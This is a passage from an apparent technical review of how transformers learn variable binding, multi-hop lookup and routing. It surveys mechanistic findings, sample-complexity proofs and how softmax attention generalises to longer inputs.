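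The distractors matter because models exploit regularities in such programs. Models found shortcuts in early versions of the task, which had fewer or shorter distractor chains. Wu and colleagues therefore made their program generator favour extending chains that were already long, so the longest chain often leads to a wrong answer.

The model has 12 layers with 8 heads each, vectors of 512 numbers and 37.8 million parameters. It trained on 450,000 programs, and its accuracy on new ones rose in three stages:

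| Training steps | Accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | answers with some digit, close to chance |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | answers with the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
| by 105,400 | over 99.9% | follows the chain |

The shortcut in the middle stage works because line 1 always assigns a digit (there is no earlier variable to refer to) and long chains tend to start near the top. During this stage the model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1 and about 65% when it was on line 2.

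All six training runs with different random seeds went through the same stages. Wu and colleagues also trained a model on data that left out 10% of the possible letter-digit pairings, and it did about as well when the test included them. So the final solution doesn't depend on having seen a particular variable hold a particular number.

### How the trained model follows a chain

Take the chain `b = 8`, `q = b`, `z = q`, followed by a query for z. Activation patching shows the 8 moving forward through the program. It starts at the token 8, moves to the b on the right of `q = b`, then to the q on the right of `z = q`, and finally to the query. Wu and colleagues identified the heads that carry it, where 6.5 means head 5 in layer 6:

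| Step | Heads |
|---|---|
| First hop | 6.5, with a smaller contribution from 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| Copy to the output position | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 takes part in both the second and the third hop, which suggests that the model encodes a value similarly at different points in the chain.

The model also represents names and values separately. On the right-hand side of each assignment, Wu and colleagues found 10 directions in the residual stream that predict the digit and 26 that predict the name of the variable on the left. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did in 87%. Training therefore produced something close to separate blocks for the name and the value, although the architecture has no built-in blocks.

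Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the values of all variables from the vector at the end of each line. The best probe got 31% of the assigned variables right and recovered the complete state in only 9% of cases. They suggest that the model tracks only the bindings it needs. But a token can attend only to earlier tokens, so the model's processing of the first 16 lines can't depend on which variable line 17 asks for, and it has to treat the distractors the same way. The probes more likely failed because each line holds its own binding and no single vector contains them all.

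### The shortcut under the general circuit

The model kept its line-1 shortcut but lost its line-2 shortcut. When the answer is on line 1, the digit still moves to the end of the program in the first layers, and patching it there changes the answer more than 80% of the time throughout training. When the answer is elsewhere, the general circuit overrides the line-1 shortcut.

The model still relies on a rule that it learned for a fixed program length, which causes errors outside the training range. On programs of 2 to 25 lines, it stayed accurate if the answer was on line 2 or later. If the answer was on line 1, accuracy dropped sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. A model that always followed the chain would have no trouble with line 1.

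Wu and colleagues also tested chains of up to 13 hops. Accuracy stayed high when the answer was below line 2 and fell with the number of hops when it was on line 1. This is good evidence of generalisation to chains slightly longer than four hops, but the results for the longest chains are harder to interpret. A circuit that moves the digit one hop per layer, starting in layer 6 of 12, would run out of layers well before 13 hops. The model might be using the doubling trick, in which each layer doubles the reach of a pointer, but nobody has shown that it does.

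The 13-hop test may also be easy to pass by accident. If these programs kept the usual 16 assignments, only three lines are off the chain, so an answer below line 2 must be on line 3 or 4. If it is on line 4, every later line refers to a variable, so the answer is the last digit in the program. If it is on line 3, the answer is still the last digit unless the one off-chain line below it assigns a digit.

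The patching evidence also gets weaker as chains get longer. In four-hop programs, the signal disappeared after the second right-hand token, even though the model answered correctly. Several heads may carry the value in parallel, so that replacing the activation at one place has no effect, but the mechanism at four hops has not been established.

Rebinding seems to be missing from the programs. The project's online glossary, *Attention Heads*, gives the rule that a variable with several assignments takes the most recent one, but the published example programs assign each letter only once. Sixteen letters drawn at random with replacement from 26 would include a repeat 99.7% of the time, so the generator probably prevents repeats. Wu and colleagues report no separate result for rebinding. Their model learned to look up and dereference variables, but its mechanism may or may not pick the latest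 of two matching assignments.

### Feeding a lookup into an adder

A general binding mechanism should also pass its result to whatever computation comes next. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on sums modulo 59, in which each operand was either a number or one of 12 variables. They held about 30% of the 3,481 possible pairs of numbers out of training, whether the numbers were written directly or assigned to variables, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 was also missing from any sequence with c = 1. They also never let certain variables appear as the first operand, or certain others as the second.

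The trained model got 99.4% of the missing pairs right and 99.6% of the sums with variables in unfamiliar positions. The lookup is a modified induction head. At the final equals sign, the first layer collects the operands' names and the second uses them to find the assigned numbers. When an operand is already a number, the second layer's head copies it directly. The vector that reaches the final MLP is almost identical in both cases, so a single adder handles both. By contrast, the feed-forward networks that Csordás and colleagues trained on two sums learned addition separately for each one.

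The model mastered plain addition in the first 5,000 steps and then learned to look up variables within about 100 steps. Until roughly step 16,000 it still failed when one particular variable, b, was the second operand, because the equals sign attended too weakly to it. In another run it had trouble with k as the first operand. To generalise, the model also had to see at least a quarter of all number pairs, and sums of two variables had to be at least a fifth as common as sums of two numbers.

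Exoo and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of the model, that an existing adder helps the lookup develop. If the adder works, the loss falls when attention brings it the right number, so the first training step on sums with a variable mainly strengthens the match between identical names. This explains why the model reuses its adder. However, each lookup is only one hop, and the test uses only names and numbers from training.

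### Why the circuit appears late

Both models' accuracy on variables stayed low and then improved suddenly. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, trace such delays to the softmax. The training signal that raises a token's attention score is proportional to the attention the token already receives. If the correct token scores 5 below a favoured one, it gets under 1% of the attention, and its training signal shrinks in proportion. A head that has settled on an easy pattern therefore shifts very slowly to a better token.

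A small transformer trained on synthetic code behaved as this account predicts. Its attention first concentrated on tokens like `=` and `;`. The gradients for variable names stayed small while the model was still making many errors, then rose sharply. Accuracy rose when attention to the operands exceeded attention to the punctuation.

The line-1 digit may have played the role of the punctuation in Wu and colleagues' model, but nobody has measured the gradients there. On this account, chain of thought should help in training because each intermediate step the model must write out has its own error signal, which doesn't have to pass through the rest of the computation.

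### Does the architecture or the data decide?

A long-standing criticism of neural networks is that they learn about particular symbols instead of relations between symbols. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, prove that this holds for fully connected networks but not for transformers. In their simplest task, the model must tell whether two symbols are the same. It trains on strings such as AA and AB and is tested on strings of new symbols, such as CC and CD.

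A fully connected network fails on new symbols no matter how much data it gets, because it has a separate set of input weights for each symbol at each position. If C and D are absent from training, swapping their labels in just the second position leaves every training example unchanged but turns CC into CD. The random initial weights are equally likely before and after the swap, so the trained network is as likely to answer "same" for CD as for CC. A transformer represents C by the same vector in both positions, so attention can measure whether two vectors match even if the symbol is new. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that a wide one-layer transformer solves all tasks of this type, given enough examples and enough different symbols.

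The positive result is for tasks where the answer is a number, such as +1 for "same". If the answer is itself a symbol, wide transformers fail even to copy one they didn't see in training, because they never learned to output it. Adding one trainable parameter per head, which lets the head pass a vector through unchanged, fixes this. So copying, the most basic form of block routing, can fail on new symbols even in an architecture that compares them well.

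*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about architecture. Each prompt has three tokens that demonstrate a rule, then two that start a new example for the model to complete. After "kite moon kite rain salt" the answer is "rain", because the demonstration has the form ABA. After "kite moon moon rain salt" it is "salt", because the form is ABB. This is conditional routing, since the model copies the fourth or fifth token depending on whether the third matches the first or the second.

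Li and Webb first looked inside a 12-layer transformer trained on this task. Three heads in an early layer attend from the third token to the earlier token that matches it, and their output depends on the rule but hardly on the tokens. To measure how much a model relies on such a code, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third token over many ABA prompts and over many ABB prompts. They then subtracted one average from a new prompt's activations and added the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts for which the model switches to the answer under the opposite rule. It rose with every kind of diversity they tried:

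| What varied | Flip rate with little diversity | Flip rate with more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Different training prompts | near 0% with 200 | 100% with 100,000 |
| Vocabulary | 0% with 50 tokens, 5% with 100 | close to 100% with 500 or more |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 5% with 2 | 95% with 10 |
| Tokens that only ever fill role A or only role B | near 0% if all do | 98% if none do |

The number of prompts is the weakest evidence here, because the models trained on few prompts memorised the answers and didn't generalise at all, so their low flip rate is no surprise. The role restriction is more informative, because these models did well on ordinary test prompts at every level of restriction. But when Li and Webb reversed the roles in the test, a model with a vocabulary of 100 and fully restricted roles failed. Models with a larger vocabulary passed even when trained under the same restriction.

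A small vocabulary delays the rule-based solution but doesn't prevent it. In Li and Webb's experiments with a 50-token vocabulary, the 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0% when its accuracy first reached 95%, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A two-layer model with half a million parameters took longer to reach that accuracy, but its flip rate was already 96% when it did. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical shortcut.

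They then changed the architecture. The flip rate stayed at 100% in a transformer whose MLP had different weights at each position, and in one that used the same matrix for queries, keys and values. It was about 90% when a small network replaced the dot product in the attention score. Even an MLP without attention reached 100% in all five runs, although it took about 40,000 steps to become accurate, compared with 20,000 for the transformer. On a second task, where the model reads "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and must answer "tall", a transformer and an MLP both had flip rates of 100%.

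These results are consistent with the proof about fully connected networks. The proof is about new tokens, while Li and Webb's MLP seems to have been tested only on new combinations of tokens from its training data. With five million prompts, four different tokens per prompt and a vocabulary of 10,000, each token appears about 2,000 times in training. The MLP also first turns each token into a vector from a table that all positions share, which is part of what a classical fully connected network lacks.

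The MLP's task was also easier than interpreting a program. The tokens to compare and the tokens to copy were always in the same places, and the MLP has separate weights for each place. In Wu and colleagues' programs, the assignment that matters can be on any of 16 lines. Attention finds it with the same weights wherever it is, but an MLP would have to learn each location separately. Li and Webb say they don't know how the MLP implements its rule. The flip rate shows that a common code for the rule controls the answer, but not that the MLP has a general way to look up variables. Even their transformers developed only part of the mechanism that others have found in large language models.

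So the diversity of the training data probably determines whether a model learns a shortcut or a general mechanism, and the architecture determines how far a general mechanism generalizes. Dietz and Klakow's transformers may have lacked that diversity, since they always trained on exactly two iterations of the rule.

The clearest negative case fits this view. Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, trained transformers with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters on a world of two objects, each with a colour and a shape. Only four questions are possible, such as "shape of right", and the training data left one out. The models scored at or below chance on that question, although the input always determined the answer. Using about 25 times as many parameters, training for longer and changing the learning rate didn't help.

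Training on three cells of a two-by-two grid does little to favour a model that separates "shape" from "right", because memorising three kinds of answer fits the data equally well. In *Assign and Add*, the training set included most of the 24 combinations of variable and operand position. Ootani's models did learn to answer some of the missing questions after a small fraction of those questions appeared in training. They needed fewer of these examples when a linear classifier could identify the objects' properties from the input.

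### Choosing between procedures

The models so far choose which value or token to fetch, but a model could also choose which procedure to apply. *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) tests this with a benchmark called RouteBench. The model sees a list of inputs with their outputs and must predict the output for a new input. The data favour one of four statistical methods, and the format of the prompt doesn't indicate which. Ridge regression suits data in which many input variables each have a small effect, and lasso suits data in which only a few variables matter. Huber regression suits data with outliers, and nearest-neighbour prediction suits data in which the rule linking inputs to outputs differs between regions of the input space.

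Zhang and Ma trained ordinary transformers with 44 to 612 million parameters, without indicating which method was best. They compared these transformers with several explicit routers that were given the four methods. In the table, "gap closed" is 0% if a system's error matches that of the best single method and 100% if it matches that of a router that always picks the right method. The route score measures how often the system's answer is closest to the right method's answer, with 100 as a perfect score.

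| System | Gap closed | Route score |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0% | 48.2 |
| Weighted blend of methods that adapts to the prompt | 61.8% | 72.8 |
| Learned router that picks a method | 70.8% | 77.9 |
| Transformer, 44 million parameters | 5.6% | 56.4 |
| Transformer, 306 million parameters | 80.9% | 84.1 |
| Transformer, 612 million parameters | 86.5% | 85.8 |
| Router given hand-computed statistics of the data | 83.1% | 87.5 |

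The large transformers beat both learned alternatives, and the largest also had a lower error than the router with hand-computed statistics. Performance depended heavily on scale, and the smallest transformer barely improved on a single method. A linear probe could decode the preferred method from the middle layers, but could decode the answer only from later layers. This is consistent with the model first identifying the kind of data and then solving the problem.

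To test whether the model uses this information, Zhang and Ma copied the part of the activations that encodes the method from one prompt to another. The 306-million-parameter model's answer moved closest to the new method's in 73.8% of cases, while the answers kept 96.7% of their quality. Pushing the model towards a wrong method should reduce quality more than this, because the best single method has an error 59% higher than a router that always picks correctly. Many of the switches may have happened where two methods gave almost the same answer, so a small change in the model's answer changed which one was closest. The switch rate includes such near-ties, although Zhang and Ma also ran analyses that filter them out.

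The route score has a similar weakness. An ideal predictor that is unsure what kind of data it is seeing would average the methods, weighting each by how likely it is to be right. When the data clearly favour one method, this average is almost the same as choosing that method, so a model that blends methods would score about the same as one that chooses between them.

Zhang and Ma call the closest method a stand-in for the model's internal choice and do not claim to have found a discrete router. They limit their conclusion to transformers trained on RouteBench and do not extend it to pretrained language models or to tasks such as mathematics and code generation.

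## How much training data does learning to route take?

The transformers in Li and Webb's experiments learned a general rule only after training on enough different prompts. Theorists study how the number of examples needed grows with input length and chain length by reducing routing to a simple learning problem. Each input names a few positions, and the model must fetch the blocks there and compute something from them.

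Sparse token selection is the simplest version. The input is T vectors and a list of q positions, and the answer is the average of the vectors at those positions. For the numbers 4, −1, 2, 0, 3 and the list {2, 5}, the answer is (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. In q-sparse token regression, every position has its own list, and the model must learn an unknown function g of the listed values. If g multiplies two numbers, and for the same input position 1 lists (2, 5) and position 2 lists (1, 3), their outputs are −3 and 8. The lists change from input to input, so fixed routing cannot solve either task.

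### Learning to select tokens

Gradient descent can learn sparse token selection, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*. Their transformer has one layer and one head, and its weights start at zero. Every position is equally likely to be on the list, so training treats all positions alike and changes only two numbers. One scales the fetched values, and the other, C, sets how strongly the head prefers listed positions. With one-hot position codes, each listed position receives the weight

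$$\frac{1}{q+(T-q)e^{-C}}.$$

With 200 tokens and three listed positions, the listed positions together start with 1.5% of the attention and reach 99% when C is about 8.8. Wang and colleagues prove that C keeps growing and that the error goes to zero.

A fully connected network needs at least T × d neurons in its first layer to solve the task exactly, where d is the length of each vector. With fewer, some direction in the input has no effect on the network, although the answer depends on every direction. For T = 200, d = 5 and q = 3, the stated minimum error is about 0.0017, compared with 1.67 for a network that always answers zero. But the argument applies to each missing neuron separately, so a first layer of 500 neurons instead of 1,000 has at least half the error of always answering zero. The transformer's vectors need only about d + q log T entries.

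The proof counts training steps, not examples, because it computes each gradient over the entire distribution, as if data were unlimited. In the paper's experiment, the model converged after about 10,000 steps with 256 fresh examples each, or about 2.6 million in total. Wang and colleagues left open how many examples the model actually needs.

### Why longer inputs need few extra examples

Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, answered a version of that question for q-sparse token regression. The table shows how the number of examples grows with the input length N:

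| Architecture | All positions share one list | Each position has its own list |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | at least about N × d | at least about N × d |
| Recurrent network | almost independent of N | at least a power of N |
| One-layer transformer with q heads | almost independent of N | almost independent of N |

Each transformer head only has to learn to match the position code on its list with the same code elsewhere in the sequence, and this comparison is the same for position 3 and position 3,000. A slight dependence on N remains because the match score must grow with the logarithm of N, as in the hand-set lookup.

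A feed-forward network has separate weights for each position. When it trains with weight decay, which shrinks weights that the data do not support, its first-layer weights end up as combinations of the training inputs. Its output therefore does not depend on any part of an input that is perpendicular to all the training examples. If each input has N tokens of d numbers each, a network trained on n examples has at least 1 − n/(Nd) times the error of always answering zero, even if it is infinitely wide. For 1,000 tokens of 10 numbers each, 5,000 examples leave at least half of that error.

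A recurrent network reads tokens one at a time and keeps a summary of what it has read. If all positions share one list, the summary needs to hold only q tokens. If each position has its own list, almost any token could matter later, and solving the task takes weights whose size grows at least as fast as the square root of N. Memorising a small training set takes smaller weights, so a training method that favours small weights memorises the set instead of learning the task.

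The transformer needs at least q heads for this result. With fewer heads, it fails on some functions g even with unlimited data, although one head is enough for a plain average. The hand-set A-to-E rule also used one head per fetched variable.

These guarantees assume more than the table suggests. The transformer's bound applies to a method that finds the best weights of limited size. Gradient descent might not find them, although the trained attention weights matched the theoretical solution in an experiment with N = 100. The bound for recurrent networks applies only to a method that picks the smallest weights that fit the data. The guarantees also assume that the inputs are well behaved, that a small network can approximate g, and that each position receives the codes of its listed positions in the form its query needs. In a program, the model would first have to find where `a` is.

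The softmax seems to matter too. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) cites a proof that softmax attention reaches the best possible error when a single token determines the answer, while linear attention, which has no softmax, fails.

The number of training examples needed also grows slowly with input length for a much wider range of tasks. *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer with L layers and W weights needs on the order of LW log(WT) examples to learn anything it can represent from inputs of length T. This holds for hard attention and a learner that can find weights that fit the data. The bound is far too loose to predict how much data is needed in practice. For the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million weights, it gives roughly a hundred billion examples.

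### Each extra hop multiplies the data

When the facts are in the weights, extra hops increase the training data needed far more than extra length does. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models from random weights on facts about invented people. Profiles give facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and a question might ask for the teacher of Jennifer's instructor. The model must answer in a single forward pass. It trains on all the profiles and a random sample of the questions, and is tested on other questions.

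The table gives the smallest number of training questions in their tests that led to more than 80% accuracy, and the share of all possible questions that this represents:

| World | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 people, 10 relations | 4,000 (80%) | 20,000 (40%) | 80,000 (16%) |
| 500 people, 20 relations | 20,000 (50%) | 200,000 (25%) | 2,000,000 (12.5%) |

The two-hop numbers are upper limits, since Yao and colleagues tried no smaller sets. The models did learn to combine facts, because after training on 12.5% of the four-hop questions they answered the rest correctly. But in the larger world, accuracy jumped from 6.3% with a million four-hop training questions to 100% with two million. The amount of data needed grew in the same way for pretrained GPT-2 and for models with up to 770 million parameters.

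Yao and colleagues attribute the data requirement to the number of relation combinations, not the number of facts in a chain. When they allowed only one relation for each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from 20,000 examples. This test does not fully separate the two causes, because the model can learn two fixed relations as a single step from one person to another, which shortens the chain.

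Questions with more hops also required more layers. In the smaller world, models needed three layers to exceed 90% accuracy on two hops, four for three hops and five for four hops. Activation patching on a 12-layer model showed that this was because the model followed the chain through successive layers. At the last token of the question, the first person in the chain mattered mainly in layer 1, the second in layers 2 and 3, and later people in deeper layers.

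Yao and colleagues also prove that k hops require at least k/(8pdH) layers in the worst case, for H heads, vectors of d numbers and p bits per number. The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on the person in the question. With 12 heads and vectors of 768 16-bit numbers, the bound requires a second layer only beyond 1.2 million hops. So the bound does not explain why one extra hop needed one extra layer in the experiment.

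### Why logarithmic depth does not help here

Sanford and colleagues' construction follows k hops with about log k layers, but the facts are in the prompt, each at its own position. Yao and colleagues' questions name only the relations and one person. Robert isn't named, so he has no position where the model could look up his teacher ahead of time. The model could instead combine "teacher of" and "instructor of" into one table before it knows who the question is about, but that table has to fit into the vectors at the relation tokens.

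*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives constructions for answering k-hop questions about N people and R relations. Answering directly, without writing out the intermediate steps, takes either vectors with on the order of $R^k\log N$ numbers or an MLP with on the order of $NR$ units. With chain of thought, one layer and vectors with about $R\log N+k$ numbers are enough for any number of hops. For 500 people, 20 relations and four hops, ignoring constant factors, the vectors need 1.4 million numbers without written steps and about 180 with them.

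Logarithmic depth can be enough even when some facts are stored in the weights, if the prompt provides enough positions to work with. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies chains that alternate between facts in the prompt and facts in the weights. For example, the prompt says "John plays quarterback. The football game is on Sunday" and asks when John plays, so the model has to know that quarterbacks play football. In the formal task, the chain passes through k tables in the prompt and k hidden tables that never change, and each table shuffles N items. Every entry of a prompt table has its own position. Weights that solve this task with log₂ k + 1 layers exist, but they are hard to find.

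Suppose there are five items, and a half-trained model handles the prompt perfectly but has only two of the five entries right in each hidden table. With one hidden table, it answers 40% of questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. More generally, with f correct entries per table, its accuracy is

$$\frac1N+\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\Big(\frac{f-1}{N-1}\Big)^k.$$

With four hidden tables, this is 20.3%. The model has already learned much of each table, but its answers are barely better than guesses, so training provides almost no signal about which changes would help.

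Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that this is a general obstacle. A method that learns only from averages over the data, as gradient descent essentially does, needs $N^{\Omega(k)}$ examples or computing steps if it sees only chains of the full length. Yet about $kN\log N$ examples contain enough information to identify the hidden tables, so most of the difficulty lies in searching for the weights.

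### What easier examples change

Including shorter chains in the training data removes this obstacle. Wang, Nichani and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn the task from on the order of $k^4N^6$ examples if it trains first on one hop, then two, then four, and so on. Each stage trains one layer, which joins two of the chains that the previous layer computes. Training on all lengths at once also works, since a layer receives no useful signal until the layer below it has learned its part, and so the layers still learn in order. The proof fixes the value matrices and gives each length its own readout, but a standard transformer trained on 100,000 examples behaved similarly. It learned four-hop chains when the examples mixed one, two and four hops, and failed when they all had four.

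In Yao and colleagues' larger world, a curriculum of two-hop, then three-hop, then four-hop questions cut the four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. Counting the easier questions, the total was 232,000, still almost nine times fewer. Simply mixing the questions helped little, although it did help in Wang, Nichani and colleagues' experiment. The tasks differ in too many ways to say why. A curriculum may help because the early layers learn the first hop before the later hops need it. Without a curriculum, the layers for the first three hops all appeared at around step 17,000.

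Wu and colleagues' variable-binding model had an easier task, with its assignments in the prompt and shorter chains mixed into its training programs.

A learner could also make its own curriculum. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) study a process that updates a state T times by the same unknown rule. Labelling every intermediate state takes T labels per example. Their algorithm splits long problems into short ones and combines the solutions, so the total number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any power of T. Their proof covers only models that see just the current state and input, which excludes transformers that attend to the whole history.

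### Which facts the examples combine

Learning to route depends on which facts the training examples combine, as well as on the number of examples. In several experiments, models learned to combine two facts but could not combine facts they had seen only individually. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) found this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, even when the model recalled 97% of the single facts. None of the nine ways they tried of rewriting the data helped with people who were absent from the multi-hop examples. They suggest that a model must see a person in such examples before it can answer multi-hop questions about that person.

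*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (Venuto and Venuto, 2026) reports an exception, in which a transformer learned to combine held-out facts that appeared in no two-hop training example. A transformer looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers, so a fact it has seen only on its own may be missing from the upper layers. Venuto and Venuto added a second copy of every fact, with a filler token that moved its relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. Accuracy on combinations of the held-out facts rose from near zero to 100%. The method worked fully only if the other facts were also repeated this way, and it failed without two-hop examples of those other facts.

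Another remedy is to run the same layers more than once. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 facts and 273,600 two-hop examples. The model learned to combine facts that it had never combined before only when it ran its layers at least twice, because every pass has access to the same stored facts. It failed with a single pass, as did an ordinary eight-layer model.

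### Learning to search a graph

Graph search needs many dependent steps, but a model that writes out each step can learn it from small pieces. In depth-first search, the model moves from a node to an unvisited neighbour and goes back when there is none. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search. One head of the second layer finds the current node's neighbours and subtracts those already visited. The other head finds the node to return to.

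The model was trained on one small graph with randomly relabelled nodes. The proof shows that its loss on every graph with N nodes shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-(N-1)/N}$, where t is the training time. At that rate, doubling the training time for 16 nodes nearly halves the loss. The experiment ran for 10 million steps, each with 128 relabelled copies of the graph. The model got most test cases from 300 random graphs right after the equivalent of about 800 steps, or 100,000 copies. The hardest cases, where a node also has an edge back to the node the search came from, took the equivalent of about 400,000 steps.

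Ma and Sojoudi do not prove how many examples the model needs. They also fixed the first layer and the value matrices, and trained only the parts of the second layer that determine where its heads attend. Their result is still informative about how much data learning to route takes, because the loss covers every move and the model never has to learn a hidden intermediate step.

Transformers therefore need little data to learn routing when the input names the source or when the training loss covers each lookup. They need a lot of data when one lookup determines the next and the loss covers only the final answer. By this measure, a single application of Dietz and Klakow's conditional rule takes little data to learn, but their loss never covered the state between two applications.

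## Does routing learned on short inputs carry over to longer ones?

Most of the bounds on training data assume that test inputs are as long as the training inputs. Programs and documents are often longer, and a lookup that is almost exact on short inputs can fail on long ones. It fails either because the head spreads its attention over too many positions or because the wrong position gets the highest score. Sharper attention doesn't help in the second case.

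### How attention spreads out

Suppose a head has learned to look up one of 100 keys and gives the right key 99% of the attention weight. If all the wrong keys score equally, the gap formula gives a difference of ln(99 × 99), or about 9.2, between the right key's score and theirs. On a longer input, the head's parameters stay the same, so the gap does too, but the number of wrong keys grows.

| Keys | Weight on the right key |
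|---|---|
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 9% |

With 10,000 keys, each wrong key gets only about 0.005% of the weight, but together they get slightly more than half. Whether the answer is wrong depends on the values they hold. If the values are digits and all ten are equally common, the right digit still gets about 55% of the weight and every other digit about 5%. If all the wrong keys hold the same wrong digit, that digit gets more weight than the right one. Even in the first case, the copy is no longer exact, and the MLP step that rounds a block in the hand-set lookup would turn the 0.55 into about 0.6 instead of 1.

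Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that attention in a transformer with a fixed vocabulary must eventually spread out as the input gets longer. The scores in each head stay within a fixed range, however long the input is. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$ for n positions, so all the weights shrink toward zero as n grows.

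The input length at which this matters depends on δ. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two Gemma language models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens, and it averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger. At that length, the gap formula caps every weight at about 7% when δ is 5.7. But the sharpest head in the larger model had a δ of 32.7, which would allow a sharp lookup among more than 10¹³ positions, so the theorem has no practical consequences for such heads.

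The theorem also requires the scores to stay bounded, and those of the hand-set position lookup, with keys $(2j, -j^2)$, do not. Neighbouring positions score 1 below the right one, the next ones 4 below and the ones after that 9 below, so distant positions get almost no weight. The right position keeps about 56% of the weight at any length, or over 99.9% if the scores are multiplied by 10. The number of positions scoring close to the top therefore matters more than the length of the input.

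Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, turn this into a rule for how much to multiply the scores. Let N(t) be the number of positions that score within t of the best one, including the best. The multiplier should then grow like

$$\Lambda=\max_{t>0}\frac{\ln N(t)}{t}.$$

If the multiplier on the attention scores grows more slowly than Λ, attention spreads over the top-scoring positions, and if it grows faster, a single position gets all the weight. Λ is ln n when every other position scores 1 below the best. For the position lookup, Λ is ln 3 at any length, because only three positions score within 1 of the best.

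Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) had already derived the multiplier log n for a simplified model in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*. Practical methods use different powers of log n. The Qwen models use log n itself, and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, uses roughly its square. Hayase and Karakida tested one Qwen model beyond its training length of 8,192 tokens, and powers between 2 and 2.5 worked best. In a small GPT model that learned its own multipliers, the best fit was a power of 0.4 to 0.5. We would expect such differences from their formula, since the number of close competitors differs between models.

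### Sparse and hard attention

Another remedy is to give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) replaces softmax with entmax, which gives zero weight to any position whose score falls below a threshold. Extra tokens that score below the threshold then don't affect the head's output. An adaptive version, ASEntmax, also learns how each head should rescale its scores with length.

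The first five rows below are for small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens, and the last row is for larger language models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens. "Recall" means looking up the values of several keys, and "needle" means finding a number hidden in a long text.

| Task and test length | Softmax | Softmax with log n scaling | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 4,096 tokens | 97.8% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
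| Recall, 65,536 tokens | 3.0% | 26.7% | 95.3% |
| Reverse, 256 tokens | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Sort, 256 tokens | 0% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Sort, 512 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Needle, 16,000 tokens | 0.8% | 75.2% | 97.4% |

The recall results look like dispersion, since accuracy holds up over a wide range of lengths and then collapses. Reversing and sorting fail much earlier. Going from 64 to 256 tokens raises the required gap by only 1.4, so the softmax models probably had other problems too. The scoring also counts an output as wrong if any token is wrong, so a model that gets each token right independently 98% of the time would produce a perfect 256-token output less than 1% of the time.

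Hard attention goes further, but Veličković and colleagues warn that it can hurt an already trained model because the highest score may belong to the wrong item. They trained a network to pick the highest-priority item from sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384.

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, trained the same kind of network and found why hard attention doesn't fix its failures on longer inputs. Each item also belongs to one of ten classes, and the network's scores had a small error for each class, equal to 0.2% to 0.6% of the priority range. With 16 items, evenly spread priorities are about 6% of the range apart, so the errors do no harm. With 4,096 items, they are about 0.024% apart, and the network often ranks items by class instead of priority. With hard attention, it was right on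 only 36.3% of such sets.

Hard attention works when the scores are good. Another of Mohsenvand's networks compares items' priorities directly and counts how many items outrank each one. On 4,096 items, it got 42% right with the soft counts it used in training, and at least 99.96% when the same weights were used with hard counts.

Looped models can also lose accuracy because errors build up from one pass to the next. In Mohsenvand's depth-first search experiment, a looped model scored the correct answer about 15 points above the highest-scoring wrong one at depths like those in training. Deeper in the search, this margin fell to between 4.4 and −0.6.

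### Copying with and without repeats

Copying a string can fail even if attention is perfectly sharp. An induction head finds where the last output token appears in the original string and copies the token that follows it there. If all the tokens are different, there is only one match, so the rule works at any length up to the size of the vocabulary. But in the string `a b a c`, the letter `a` has two matches, one followed by `b` and the other by `c`, and the head returns a mix of both.

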